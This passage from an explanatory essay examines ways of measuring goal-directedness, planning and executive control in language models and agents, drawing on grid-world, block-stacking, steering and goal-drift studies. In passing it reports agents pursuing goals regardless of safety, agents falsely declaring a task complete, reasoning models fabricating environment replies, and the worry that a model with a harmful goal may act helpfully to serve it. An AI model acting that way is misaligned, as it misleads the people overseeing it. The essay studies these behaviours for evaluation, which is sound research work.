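| Usually avoids it | 20% | 0.19 |
| Always avoids it | 0% | 0.69 |

A mouse that always goes left is perfectly predictable, but it scores zero for goal-directedness because knowing where the cheese is doesn't help us predict what the mouse will do. A mouse that always avoids the cheese scores as high as one that always gets it, since neither result is likely to be an accident. MacDermott and colleagues note that anyone who objects to this can give the mouse that avoids the cheese a negative score.

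Doubling the utilities doesn't change the score, because the best β is then half as large. A system scores zero for any goal it can't affect. But the maximum score grows with the number of decisions and options, so scores from different tasks aren't directly comparable. For example, ten decisions like the mouse's could produce a score of 6.9.

#### The marble again

This measure compares the goal's predictions only with chance, so it leaves out Dennett's requirement that the goal predict better than a mechanical description. Suppose we treat a marble in a bowl as deciding which way to roll, with the bottom as its goal. It rolls toward the bottom whichever side it is on, so it scores 0.69 for each decision between two directions, the same as the perfect mouse. Orseau and colleagues' calculation would probably class the marble as a device, because "it rolls downhill" is such a simple description.

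One could reply that a marble makes no decisions because it has no options. In a post on the Alignment Forum, MacDermott, Fox and colleagues say that an agent needs a set of options, but that its most important feature is adaptation. The pianist adapts when she looks for the right keys on a restrung piano, whereas a marble wouldn't roll uphill even if that were the only route to the bottom. But the maximum-entropy score doesn't test for adaptation, because it measures prediction in only one set of circumstances. MacDermott and colleagues leave the extension to changed circumstances for future work.

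#### When nobody knows the goal

An evaluator who doesn't know what a system might be aiming at can search through many utility functions for the one that gives the highest goal-directedness score. The search has to exclude goals about the system's own outputs. Otherwise any system that always responds to the same situation in the same way, including Shah's twitching robot, gets the maximum score. For this reason, MacDermott and colleagues think scoring a language model for goals about the text it produces wouldn't be very insightful.

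They tried both versions in CliffWorld, a simulated grid of 4 by 10 squares. A program had to reach a corner without going over a cliff, while wind blew it an extra square toward the cliff 30% of the time. As they made its choices more random, its scores fell toward zero. They also made the task easier by enlarging the goal. The best possible behaviour scored 37.8 when the goal was one square and 16.8 when it was three, but 18.9 when it was four. Reaching a larger goal is weaker evidence of goal-directedness, because more ways of behaving would reach it. When they searched for the goal instead of specifying it, the score stayed between about 32 and 35. The program always headed for the nearest goal squares, so a narrower goal predicted its path better than the one they had set.

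A high score for a goal also doesn't show that the system pursues it for its own sake. MacDermott and colleagues prove that if a decision affects one thing only through another, the system scores at least as high for the intermediate thing. A mouse that fetches cheese only to attract a mate will score at least as high for getting cheese as for attracting a mate. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026), which studies a model in a grid world, raises a similar concern about AI safety, that a system with a harmful goal may behave helpfully because doing so serves that goal. An experimenter could spoil the outcome for a rat and see whether the behaviour stops, but it is often unclear what the equivalent test would be for an AI system.

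### Separating pursuit of the goal from ability

A mouse that finds the cheese 80% of the time may not want it much, or it may have a poor sense of smell, and either way it scores 0.19. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, try to separate these explanations. They define goal-directedness as a system's propensity to use the resources and capabilities it has to achieve a given goal:

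GD = (actual return − random return) / (return from full use of its capabilities − random return)

Return is how well the system does on the task. A system that acts at random scores 0 for goal-directedness, and one that makes full use of its capabilities scores 1, even if it does the task badly.

In one run, three blocks are 8.86, 8.17 and 5.10 centimetres tall, and the task is to divide them into two towers so that the lower tower is as tall as possible. The blocks can be divided in three ways, which give a lower tower of 8.86, 8.17 or 5.10 centimetres, so choosing at random gives an average of 7.38. Suppose a model could average 8.6 by making full use of its capabilities, but actually averages 8.0. Its score is (8.0 − 7.38) / (8.6 − 7.38), or about 0.51. A weaker model that also averages 8.0 scores 1 if that is the best it can do.

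Everitt and colleagues estimate how well a model would do if it fully used its capabilities. They split each task into subtasks, test the model on each one separately, and use the results to simulate the whole task 10,000 times. For example, they take the true heights of some blocks, add errors like those the model made when it only had to measure a block, and select the blocks that seem best based on the resulting heights.

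#### Four tasks with blocks

The models worked in a text-based world of three, four or five blocks, each between 5 and 10 centimetres tall. When a model measured a block, it got a noisy reading, with a typical error of 10% of the height. It could measure as often as it liked. There were four main tasks:

- Information Gathering: measure the blocks and build the tallest possible tower from two of them.
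- Cognitive Effort: given the heights, say how to divide the blocks into two towers so that the lower one is as tall as possible.
- Plan and Execute: work out such a division and also build it. Each action had a 20% chance of turning into a random one, and each update from the environment had a 20% chance of including an irrelevant passage from Wikipedia.
- Combined: do the same without being told the heights.

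Everitt and colleagues tested eight models: Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude 3.5 Haiku; OpenAI's GPT-4o, GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-3.5 Turbo; and Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Gemini 1.5 Flash. Most didn't make full use of their capabilities. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest, and it is unclear from the results whether they fell short at all.

The clearest problem was that models stopped measuring too soon. All of them took fewer readings per block when measuring was only one step in a larger task. In one run, Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each block once, remarked that it should probably take more readings, then built a poor tower without doing so. Taking fewer readings isn't always a mistake, though. In another run, the same model measured the two tallest blocks four times each and the others only once, and built the best possible tower. Taking fewer readings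 doesn't in itself lower the score, which depends only on the towers.

The most successful models weren't always the most goal-directed. On Plan and Execute, no model performed perfectly, but Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash did about as well as their separate abilities predicted. GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-4o were nearly perfect at building a tower that someone else had specified, yet did no better than the other models on the whole task, so they scored lower on goal-directedness.

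Everitt and colleagues tested whether the models did worse on larger tasks because the conversations were longer. They led the Gemini models through the subtasks one at a time in a single long conversation. The models generally did better than when they had to manage the whole task themselves, though Gemini 1.5 Flash was an exception in some settings. Telling Gemini 2.0 Flash to "really go for it" improved its towers, and telling it that its answer didn't matter made them worse, but even with encouragement it remained well below the level its abilities predicted.

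In a separate test, the models had to stack 15 blocks, but the tower fell at a certain height, and they could then stop or start again. In one run, an earlier GPT-4 model stopped after its tower fell at five blocks. In another, Gemini 1.5 Pro's tower fell at 11, and it started again and stacked all 15. Apart from the Gemini models, those that rebuilt more tended to score higher on the main tasks. The models also ranked fairly similarly across those tasks, which suggests the score measures something about the model and not just the task.

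#### What counts as full capability

For their main score, Everitt and colleagues treat a model's errors on the height-measuring test as the limit of its ability. In a separate comparison, they treat the number of readings it takes on the same test as a sign of how goal-directed it is. These uses conflict because, if a model stops early when it isn't fully pursuing the goal, its errors make it look less capable than it is, and its main score comes out too high.

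The effect could be large. In several published runs, models stopped after three or five readings. For a block 8 centimetres tall, the typical error is about 0.36 centimetres after averaging five readings and would be about 0.11 after averaging 50. A model that can average five numbers can presumably average 50. Everitt and colleagues assume that short tasks demand less goal-directedness than long ones, which is plausible. But a system that took one reading per block in every task would score about 1 on Information Gathering. The score therefore detects a drop in effort from short tasks to long ones better than it detects low effort throughout.

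The score also covers only the goal in the prompt. A model that stops measuring early may be doing well at another goal its developers trained it to pursue, such as keeping its answers short.

#### Newer models

Everitt and colleagues queried the models in March and April 2025, and all eight are now several generations old. The study left out reasoning models, which often made up the environment's replies. Later studies of goal pursuit in newer models used different measures, so their results don't show whether those models would build better towers.

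*Just Do It!?* (2025) tested agents that operate computers, including ones based on GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4. It measured "blind goal-directedness", a tendency to pursue a goal regardless of whether doing so is feasible, safe or reliable. The average rate was 80.8%, and Claude Opus 4 had the lowest at 63.3%. *Language Model Goal Selection Differs from Humans' in a Self-Directed Learning Task* (2026) compared models with people in a game where switching goals was sometimes the better choice. Claude Sonnet 4.5 switched in only 10 of 40 rounds of testing. GPT-5 had a stronger bias toward its current goal than people did, and completed slightly fewer goals, an average of 36.7 against 38.6 for people.

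These results suggest that a model that keeps rebuilding the falling tower is not necessarily pursuing its goal well. It may be failing to notice that it should stop, or repeating itself out of something like habit, as Everitt and colleagues say weaker models sometimes did when taking readings.

### Is any such score objective?

Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, argue that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively. They think a score only describes how well a formal model fits a system.

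Suppose there is no cheese in the grid. No move is better than any other for getting cheese, so every mouse behaves optimally, even one that wanders at random, and every mouse has a maximum-entropy score of zero. Rajcic and Søgaard conclude from the mice's optimal behaviour that the definition is too permissive. They accept in a note that the score is zero, but answer that zero is also the highest possible score in this grid, so all behaviours are equally directed toward the cheese. The behaviours are equal only in that none of them provides any evidence of the goal. The score is in fact too strict, because a hungry mouse that searches the grid square by square also gets zero, although it is looking for cheese just as the birder is looking for a robin in an empty tree. To detect its goal, an evaluator would have to test it in other grids, including some with cheese.

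Now suppose a black hole replaces the cheese and swallows the mouse whichever way it goes. If every way of behaving earns the same utility, the method can only predict random behaviour, so the score is zero. Rajcic and Søgaard say the result depends on whether we describe the mouse's choice as affecting the outcome, but the score seems to be zero under either description. They suggest that Everitt and colleagues' measure might work better because it accounts for limited abilities. However, the actual, random and best possible returns are all equal here, so its formula divides zero by zero.

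A more serious difficulty is deciding how finely to describe a goal. The mouse might want this piece of cheese, any cheese, protein, or just to stop being hungry. It might want to eat the cheese now or save it for later. An experimenter can answer many of these questions by setting up situations where two descriptions predict different behaviour, such as by replacing the cheese with nuts. In CliffWorld, she could block the nearest goal squares to find out whether the program was aiming at those squares or at the whole region. But she can't test every description, and she can only compare scores for goals that somebody has thought of.

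Goal-directedness is harder to score from behaviour in AI systems than in mice. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) observes that we can usually guess an animal's motives, such as feeding or fleeing, and so infer what it believes from what it does. With a language model, we may be unsure of both its goals and its beliefs, and many combinations of the two will fit the same behaviour.

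Rajcic and Søgaard also consider two mice that can see each other. If one moves away from the cheese, it may be bluffing or it may have a poor sense of smell, and the other has to work out which. Each mouse's choice depends on the other's, and the causal models behind the maximum-entropy measure don't allow such cycles. One reply is that a mouse can respond only to what the other has already done, so a diagram with separate entries for each time step contains no cycle. An evaluator could also hold one mouse's way of behaving fixed and treat it as part of the other's environment. This doesn't work if both are learning from each other, and the calculations may still be too large to carry out. These problems make goal-directedness hard to measure, but they don't make it subjective.

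*The Veto Variable* (2026) answers the worry that attributing a goal is only interpretation by arguing that a formal measure makes the interpretation explicit, because the score is relative to a stated candidate goal. This seems right about the maximum-entropy measure, since two evaluators who agree on the goal, the options and the environment will calculate the same score. The reply works less well for the method of Orseau and colleagues, whose probabilities also depend on how plausible the observer finds each goal and device beforehand. *The Veto Variable* also concedes that a high score shows that *some* goal predicts the behaviour, not that this goal is the system's own.

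Looking inside the system may not remove the difficulty. Rajcic and Søgaard trained up to 1,000 small networks, each on one of two tasks, and then tried to train another program to identify a network's task from its raw weights, the numbers that training adjusts. The program did no better than chance. This doesn't establish their conclusion that networks don't encode goals directly, because the information could be in the weights in a form that the program couldn't read. A behavioural test, such as giving each network a few examples of both tasks, would probably have revealed which one it had learned.

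Rajcic and Søgaard accept that the measures can be useful if researchers state their assumptions. They would prefer to run realistic simulations of several agents and look for features such as persistence, without attributing goals. But researchers must choose the end state a system returns to before they can count it as persistent, so the simulations would involve a similar choice.

### How much the scores reveal about the three marks

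Even if all these scores are objective, they don't show whether anything is steering the system. In CliffWorld, the wind keeps pushing the program off course, so it scores well only if it responds suitably from wherever it lands. The maximum-entropy score therefore reflects some compensation. But a table listing the best move for each square would score just as well, and it would fail if the goal moved.

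Everitt and colleagues deliberately disturbed their models' actions, but their score mostly cancels out the effect. They also disturbed actions at the same 20% rate in the separate building test, which they used to estimate what each model could do. A model that never corrected a disturbed action in either setting would have a low estimated ability and perform poorly on the whole task, but it could still score close to 1. To measure compensation, they would need to compare runs with and without disturbances.

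The record of a single run can be more informative than the score. With the three blocks described earlier, one model correctly decided to leave the tallest block, at 8.86 centimetres, on its own and stack the other two. It tried to pick up the tallest block, but the environment made it pick up the shortest instead. The model put that block down and picked up the tallest. It then stacked the tallest block on the middle one, which ruined its plan. When a passage about language models appeared, the model praised the explanation and declared the task complete. The lower tower was 5.10 centimetres tall instead of 8.86. The model had compensated for a disturbed action within two moves, but its later actions didn't fit the plan the correction was meant to serve.

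That is a failure of coordination, and Everitt and colleagues' score can detect it, because the score falls when a model can measure, plan and build separately but can't do them together. The score would also fall if the model took too few readings, so a low score doesn't show which happened. The maximum-entropy score can detect coordination over time when a goal requires several decisions that fit together. But it treats each decision as a single choice, so it can't show whether parts of the system are working together to make it.

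Neither score measures integration separately. A mouse that finds the cheese by smell alone gets the same 0.69 as one that combines smell, sight and memory. To tell them apart, an evaluator would have to interfere with one source of information at a time, as the Berkeley researchers did when they blurred the picture of the ridge.

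## Looking for the three marks in AI systems

The café owner can move the mug, but she can't replace the barista's idea of the mug with an idea of the sugar and see where he reaches. Researchers can do roughly that to a language model, and they can rerun the same moment hundreds of times with one thing changed. They need these experiments because language models learn from text in which people notice mistakes, make plans and stick to goals, so a model can produce words that suggest guidance even when it isn't guiding anything.

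A language model reads and writes text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each token it computes long lists of numbers, called activations, in one layer after another, and the last layer determines how likely each possible next token is. Researchers can pick out features in the activations, which are patterns that tend to go with one recognisable concept, such as cooking. They use three main tools:

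- A probe is a small separate program that researchers train to read some fact from the activations, such as where the goal is on a map.
- Steering means adding numbers to the activations while the model writes, for example to push it toward cooking.
- Patching means replacing the activations at one point with those from a different run.

A successful probe shows that the information is in the model, but the model may not be using it. Steering and patching can show whether changing the information changes what the model does.

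### Pushing a model off its topic

McKenzie, Pepper and colleagues (2026), in *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models*, ran a test similar to the mug test on Meta's Llama-3.3-70B (released December 2024) and four smaller models. They asked each model to explain how to do something and boosted an unrelated feature at every token of its answer. They set the boost so that first attempts would score about 30 out of 100 on average. Claude 4.5 Haiku graded the answers and identified where a model openly started again, using words such as "wait, that's not right".

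In one case, the question was about calculating probability and the boosted feature was about body positions. Llama-3.3-70B began by writing about standing, sitting and lying. It then wrote that it had made a mistake and explained probability fairly well, apart from a stray reference to a law of optics. The first attempt scored 0 and the second 75, although the boost stayed on throughout.

Such recoveries were rare. Llama-3.3-70B restarted in 7.4% of 4,877 steered answers, and in 3.8% it restarted and improved. The smaller models did so in fewer than 1%. Without steering, no model restarted in 7,892 answers, so the restarts were a response to the disturbance.

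About half of the restarts improved the answer, but a model that abandoned a terrible answer and drew another at random would often do better too.

#### What prompts the correction

McKenzie and colleagues compared answers matched to their questions with answers shuffled among the questions to find features that might be involved. They found 26, and disabling them cut restarts by a quarter, from 7.4% to 5.5%, while hardly affecting first attempts. Disabling random features that were equally active didn't reduce recoveries. On 20 new questions, disabling the 26 features reduced successful recoveries by 30 to 45%.

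About half of these features were more active when the text was on topic, and disabling either half reduced recoveries by a similar amount, so the features don't simply detect when the text strays off topic. Most restarts still happened with the features disabled. Those restarts may depend on other features, or other parts of the model may take over when these are missing.

To find out what triggers a restart, the researchers took off-topic openings that Llama-3.3-70B had written under steering and gave them to the same model without steering, as if it had just written them. The unsteered model restarted in 7 to 13.5% of cases, compared with 2 to 3% for the steered model on the same questions. About 95% of the unsteered restarts improved the answer, compared with about half of the steered ones. Reading the off-topic text is therefore enough to prompt a correction, so we don't need to assume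 that the model detects the steering.

The correction can still count as compensation, since a pianist also corrects a loud bass by listening to notes she has already played. The low rate of correction is more of a problem. Even without steering, the model didn't openly start again after most off-topic openings. Some answers may have drifted back to the question silently, which the grading couldn't detect.

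Staying on topic after a restart is harder to explain. Recent on-topic text makes more on-topic text likely, so the model might simply be continuing what it has just written. McKenzie and colleagues tested this using 447 recoveries, scoring steered text in three conditions:

| What came before the scored text | Average score |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 8.7 |
| An on-topic passage of matching length, written without steering | 30.4 |
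| The model's own restart | 54.5 |

The ordinary on-topic passage raised the score by about 22 points, and the model's own restart raised it by about 46. McKenzie and colleagues conclude that recent on-topic text explains roughly half of the effect. The other half might come from something inside the model that resists the steering, or from especially helpful wording in the correction. If the researchers picked the 447 answers because the recovery had succeeded, some of the gap also comes from comparing known successes with fresh attempts.

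#### Imitated corrections

A model can learn to restart its answers more often without getting better at correcting them. McKenzie and colleagues trained the smaller Llama-3.1-8B on invented examples of answers that go astray and recover. The more of these examples the training included, the more often the model restarted, but its restarts were no more likely to help. They used only one training method, and the steering may have limited how good any second attempt could be. Still, a tester should count how often restarts succeed, as well as how often they occur, to tell compensation from an imitation of it.

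Llama-3.3-70B also corrected itself far more often when the prompt told it to stop and get back on track if it noticed itself going off topic. It restarted in 31.7% of answers, and about half of those restarts still helped. So its low rate without this instruction wasn't simply due to a lack of ability.

The most useful control is to change the goal, as the café owner did. If someone boosts the feature for body positions while asking about yoga, a model guided by the question should keep writing about body positions, whereas a model that restarts whenever its activations look unusual should still restart. McKenzie and colleagues deliberately excluded features related to the question, so their results don't distinguish between these possibilities.

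### A map, a key and a door

*A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* provides evidence about integration and coordination in GPT-OSS-20B, a model that OpenAI released in August 2025. The model received a grid as text, with walls, its own position and a goal square marked, and moved one square at a time. The grids ranged from 7 by 7 to 15 by 15 squares. A move counted as correct if it lay on a shortest path to the goal. Accuracy fell from 97% on the smallest grids to 79% on the largest, and from 100% with no walls to 67% in mazes.

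They then mirrored the grids, rotated them, flipped them along a diagonal and swapped the start with the goal. These changes don't make a puzzle harder or easier, but they would cause errors in a model that had memorised common layouts or tended to move right regardless of the grid. None of the changes made a significant difference to performance. The model's moves therefore seem to depend on how the walls, its position and the goal are related, which is some evidence of integration. But the model got all this information from a single text. A stronger test would supply it from separate sources and disturb one source at a time.

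In another task, a locked door blocked the way to the goal, and the model had to fetch a key first. The prompt explained the symbols for key and door, so the model had to combine that explanation with the grid. It succeeded in all 100 runs. This looks like coordination over time, since the detour to the key is useful only for opening the door later.

But the model might have learned from descriptions of games that players pick up keys. To test this, the researchers removed the door and left the key, which made the key useless, much as devaluation makes food unappealing to a rat. The model now collected the key in 17% of runs, down from 100%, so most of the key-fetching depended on the door. The key still influenced the model's moves, because 75% of its wrong moves went toward the key. In a third layout, with two equally short paths, the model picked up a useless key in 67% of runs and reached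 the goal slightly less often than in the same grid without a key.

The researchers suggest that associations from training compete with the goal in the prompt and aren't consistently suppressed. The yellow flower that attracts the birder while she looks for a robin is a similar distraction. In both cases, guidance depends on whether anything suppresses the distraction when it interferes.

#### Reading the map

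The grid-world study also used probes to look for a map inside the model. Before the model began to reason in writing, a probe could identify about 70% of the squares correctly. Its estimates of the model's position and the goal's were, on average, within two squares of the truth, but it was much worse at identifying walls. After the reasoning, the map was harder to decode, but a second probe predicted the model's first move 66.5% of the time, up from 41.5% before the reasoning and compared with 25% for guessing. Before the reasoning, this second probe predicted all of the first five moves correctly in 7.3% of cases, compared with about 0.1% for guessing.

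A model with a faulty map of the grid might make a wrong move that is sensible given that map. The researchers therefore checked the model's mistakes against its decoded map and found that, on average, 58% of them would have been correct moves if the map had been accurate. They infer that many of the failures came from an inaccurate map rather than a lack of goal-directedness.

That is a good way to separate lack of ability from lack of guidance, but the 58% is hard to interpret without a baseline. In an open grid, two of the four possible moves often bring the model closer to the goal, so many of its mistakes would count as correct even on a map unrelated to its choices. The true grid also predicted the model's moves slightly better than the decoded map, at about 87% against 82.5%. The decoded map agreed with more moves when the researchers allowed several possible positions for the model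 and the goal, but allowing more positions makes more moves count as correct.

To test whether the model uses the map, the researchers tried to change it by patching in activations from grids where the goal or the model was in a different place. Patching a single layer at the points they had examined with probes had no effect. The model's choices changed only when they patched every layer at once, and only at the tokens for the grid or those just before the answer.

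One explanation is redundancy. The grid stays in the prompt, so if someone alters the map in one place, the model can read the right answer from another. Or the probes may have found information that the model doesn't use to choose a move. To tell which is right, a researcher could block the later steps from accessing the grid and then alter the map. If the model headed for the false goal, the map was guiding it, and the original grid had been a backup.

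### Changing the end of a line

Researchers at Anthropic got a clearer result in 2025 with Claude 3.5 Haiku, a model from late 2024. They gave it the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it" and asked for a rhyming second line, which the model ended with "rabbit". Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were already active at the line break, before the model began the second line.

When the researchers suppressed those features and boosted one for "green", both the ending and the words leading up to it changed. In another poem, Claude had followed a line about moonlight with one about a peaceful night, but with "green" boosted, it wrote about a meadow. Across 25 poems, the new line ended in the researchers' chosen word 70% of the time. In the carrot poem, the same change had an effect only when made at the line break.

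This is good evidence of coordination, because the early words of the line depended on an ending the model hadn't reached. It is better than the evidence from the grid world, where changing the decoded map in one place did nothing. But the researchers found features for a planned word in only about half of the poems they examined. In the others, the model may not have planned, or the researchers' tools may have missed the plan.

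#### Information that a model doesn't use

Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, explain why a probe alone can't establish planning. If a model writes 0, 2, 4, 6, a probe could predict many of the numbers to come, but writing them takes no planning. They count a representation of a later word as a plan only if it causes the model both to write that word and to write something beforehand that prepares for it. When a model completes "The capital of Texas" with "is Austin", a representation of Austin may cause it to write "Austin", but not "is", which the model would have written anyway.

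The simplest test uses sentences such as "Someone who handles financial records is", where the next word should be "an" because "accountant" follows. The study used Qwen-3 models from 2025 with 0.6 billion to 14 billion parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. Only the largest was consistently good at choosing "an", and it became less reliable when the features representing the word after the article were disabled. When smaller models got the article wrong, boosting those features to five times their usual strength greatly improved their choices. The smaller models thus had part of the mechanism, but its effect on their output was too weak for behaviour alone to reveal it.

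With couplets, the same models often identified a rhyme early but seldom prepared for it. Ma and Rui (2026), in *Where's the Plan?*, found a similar gap in larger models. In the largest models they tested from the Qwen3, Gemma-3 and Llama-3 families, a probe could read the coming rhyme at the line break. Ma and Rui then patched in activations from a poem with a different rhyme. This changed the rhyme up to 63% of the time in Gemma-3-27B, a Google model from 2025, but had almost no effect in Qwen3-32B and Llama-3.1-70B. Those two models looked back at the last word of the first line when they needed the rhyme.

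A model that looks back at a word may still be planning. *What's the plan?* (2026) reports signs of planning in 23 models with 1 to 32 billion parameters, using steering on rhymes and questions. The disagreement may partly be about where to look for planning. But a model that can always look back at the first line could write without a plan and find a rhyme only when it reaches the last word. To tell whether a model planned, a researcher has to change the rhyme early and see whether the middle of the line changes too.

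### Executive functions in a bare model

When researchers test AI systems for executive functions, the results depend a lot on whether they test a bare model or an agent. A bare model has only the text it is given. An agent is a model inside software that lets it use tools and often keeps records from one step to the next. The agent may pass a test that the bare model fails, just as a person with a notebook can remember more than a person without one.

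*Position* (2026), which argues that AI needs something like human long-term memory, claims that inhibition and task-switching aren't prominent in current models because models without memory of past episodes don't need them. That seems too strong, because old information can interfere within a single text. In *Unable to Forget*, Wang and Sun (2025) gave models a stream of updates that repeatedly changed the value of each of 46 categories, much as a patient's blood pressure might be 120, then 128, then 125. At the end, the model had to report the latest value in each category.

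Accuracy fell steadily each time the number of updates was multiplied. Many mid-sized models started at 100% and were close to zero by 400 updates per category. At first, their wrong answers were mostly values that had come just before the right one. Under heavier interference, they also gave values from much earlier in the stream and some that had never appeared.

Longer streams are also harder to search, so Wang and Sun kept the length fixed and varied how many categories the model had to track. Llama 4 Maverick, released in April 2025, had almost perfect accuracy with two categories and below 5% with all 46. Telling models to ignore the earlier values barely helped. A birder would be in a similar position if she knew the warbler no longer mattered but couldn't reduce its influence on her search.

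Larger models resisted interference better, so the strongest models of late 2026 probably do better than these. An agent that could run a few lines of code would avoid the problem by overwriting each old value, which would make the agent more capable without improving the underlying model's inhibition. *WMIP* (2026) raises a similar issue about keeping a running total. When 18 models had to answer without writing down any steps, their accuracy fell as the updates accumulated. A test that lets models write out the steps may therefore measure a different ability.

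#### Human tests with the hard part missing

In *CogBattery*, Hou, Jiang and colleagues (2026) gave text versions of 13 psychological tests to 54 models that anyone can download, and compared the results with published human data. In the colour-naming test, the prompt contained a colour word and a label for its text colour, and the model had to give the label. When the word and label conflicted, accuracy fell from 93% to 56% for the models and from 98% to 93% for people. The models gave the word itself on 38% of conflicting trials, compared with 4% for people.

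The models and the people both did worse when the word conflicted, but this doesn't show that the same thing was happening in both. In another task, models had to say whether a letter matched the one two places earlier. Like people, they were more likely to report a false match when the letter had appeared nearby. But they also wrongly reported a match for 33% of ordinary letters, compared with 7% for people. Many models seem to have been poor at the whole task, not just at rejecting letters that had appeared nearby.

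A perfect score can also mislead. In a test that requires pressing for one colour and holding back for another, people wrongly pressed 21% of the time, while the nine largest models, those with at least 27 billion parameters, never did. People make this mistake because they are responding quickly and have got used to pressing. The text version has no time limit, so models may have no urge to inhibit. In colour naming, the same nine models showed little or no more interference than people, which suggests that the models' poor average on that task reflected the smaller models' limited ability.

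In *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026), Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh gave the card-sorting test with the changing rule to 11 people and ten models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, both from 2025. When the cards were described in text, the best models did at least as well as people. When the cards were shown as pictures, weaker models often found the right rule and then drifted away from it, or went back to a rule that the feedback had already excluded.

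The models received a full record of earlier moves, so the test didn't require them to maintain that information themselves. Haznitrama and colleagues say the same of a second task, in which the models searched boxes for hidden tokens. People scored 0.90 from memory and 0.98 with a record of their moves. Some models scored near zero on the harder picture version even with the record. GPT-5 went from 0.63 with pictures alone to 0.99 when the researchers added a text description of the same boxes. It mainly had trouble reading the pictures, which a tester who saw only the lower score could have mistaken for poor control.

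### Changing tools in the middle of a job

*Set-shifting Behavioral Test for Harnessed Agents* (Ye, 2026) adapted the card-sorting idea for agents. Each agent scheduled meetings over 90 turns using three groups of tools that did the same job. Only one group worked at a time, and the working group changed at set points without announcement. The agent kept the full record of the session, so it could see which calls had failed.

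Ye saved each session after 40 turns and continued it in several ways. In one, the group that worked stayed the same. In another, a group that had never worked before became the only one that did. Without the unchanged case as a control, it would be hard to tell whether an agent was struggling with the change or was just unreliable. The middle columns of the table show how often the agents completed a turn's task in each case.

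| Model (2026) | Completed, no change | Completed, after the change | Accuracy, usual prompt | Accuracy, with advice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 98% | 87% | 0.14 | 0.86 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 94% | 66% | 0.38 | 0.74 |
| MiMo-V2.5 | 100% | 60% | 0.13 | 0.15 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 80% | 39% | 0.25 | 0.32 |

Ye's accuracy score multiplies the shares of calls that went to the working group in each period after a change. An agent that sent half its calls there in each of two periods would score 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. GPT-5.5 completed the most tasks after the change but had one of the lowest accuracy scores, because it often hedged by calling the working group along with one or both of the others. Some DeepSeek sessions looked more like perseveration, the tendency to continue with something that has stopped working. They settled on one group early and kept to it when it failed.

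Hedging isn't necessarily poor control, since an unneeded call didn't stop a turn from counting as complete. But an agent that calls every group doesn't have to detect any change, so its success may come from redundancy rather than switching. A tester could penalize each call. An agent that can switch should then narrow its calls to the group that works, and widen them again after a failure.

Ye did something similar with words, advising the agents to reuse whatever tool had last worked and to switch after a failure. GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro then followed the changes much more closely (last two columns), so they already had the ability but hadn't been using it. The advice hardly helped the other two, which may lack the ability or may not have followed the advice. One could find out by showing them a short record of successes and failures and asking which group to call next.

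The advice also makes success harder to interpret. GPT-5.5 switched when the prompt contained a rule for switching, whereas the birder gives up on the treetops without anyone telling her to. Following such a rule for dozens of turns still takes some maintenance, but part of the control came from the person who wrote the prompt.

### Drifting from an assigned goal

An agent on a long job also has to keep hold of the goal itself. Researchers call a gradual departure from an assigned goal "goal drift". Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026), in *Inherited Goal Drift*, measured it in a simulated investment fund. They told an agent to maximise profit, then sent it news and messages from stakeholders urging it to reduce emissions instead. No stock served both goals, so its investments showed which one it was pursuing:

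drift = 0.5 − 0.5 × (money in stocks that serve the goal − money in stocks that serve the rival goal) / total money

An agent that puts 80% of its money into profitable stocks and 20% into green ones has a drift score of 0.5 − 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.2. One that leaves everything in cash scores 0.5, although it hasn't moved toward the rival goal. A high score can therefore reflect inaction rather than drift.

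GPT-4o-mini, from 2024, drifted under this pressure. The newer models, including GPT-5.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Qwen3-235B, all from 2025, showed close to zero drift for 30 steps. Their scores may reflect good maintenance of a goal, but a model that simply continued as it had started would also score zero, because its earlier choices fill the text it is reading.

To separate these explanations, Menon and colleagues had the newer models take over from GPT-4o-mini after it had drifted. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Gemini 2.5 Flash generally continued the drift, although the instruction to maximise profit was still in place. GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini consistently returned to the goal. In a second test, the researchers let each model pursue profit for 15 steps, then rewrote its original instructions so that the goal was to cut emissions. Qwen3-235B and the standard version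 of Claude Sonnet 4.5 carried on pursuing profit. The GPT and Gemini models switched, as did the version of Claude that reasons before acting.

Zero drift therefore meant different things in different models. GPT-5.1 changed course when its goal changed and ignored a bad example, as we'd expect if its instructions were guiding it. Qwen3-235B followed whatever was in its history in both tests, so its earlier steadiness may have been closer to imitation of its own text. Or it may have noticed the new instructions but given more weight to its past decisions. In either case, the instructions weren't guiding it. Menon and colleagues found early signs that these results depend on the setting. When they moved the test to a simulated emergency room, where agents had to rank patients, taking over from a drifting model had different effects.

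Some apparent drift was a failure to carry out a goal that the model had correctly identified. In one version, agents had to reduce emissions for 32 steps and then switch to profit by themselves. After GPT-4o-mini had missed the switch, most of the newer models that took over put new money into profitable stocks but didn't sell the green ones they already held. Menon and colleagues count this as drift because the instructions told agents to use the whole budget. After taking over from a drifting model, GPT-5-mini returned fully to the profit goal only when the prompt stated that the budget included stocks it already held. To find out whether the other models had lost the goal or only mishandled the sale, one could give them the same portfolio with no history and ask them to make it as profitable as possible.

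## Deciding whether an AI system that shows the marks is an agent

An evaluator who finds the marks of guidance in a language model's behavior has to work out what showed them before asking whether that thing is an agent. The answer is less obvious than it is for the barista, who is one person. One trained model can hold thousands of conversations at once and play a different character in each, and software can give it tools, a memory and other models to work with. The marks might therefore belong to the model, to a character in one conversation, or to the whole system.

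### One order of coffee beans

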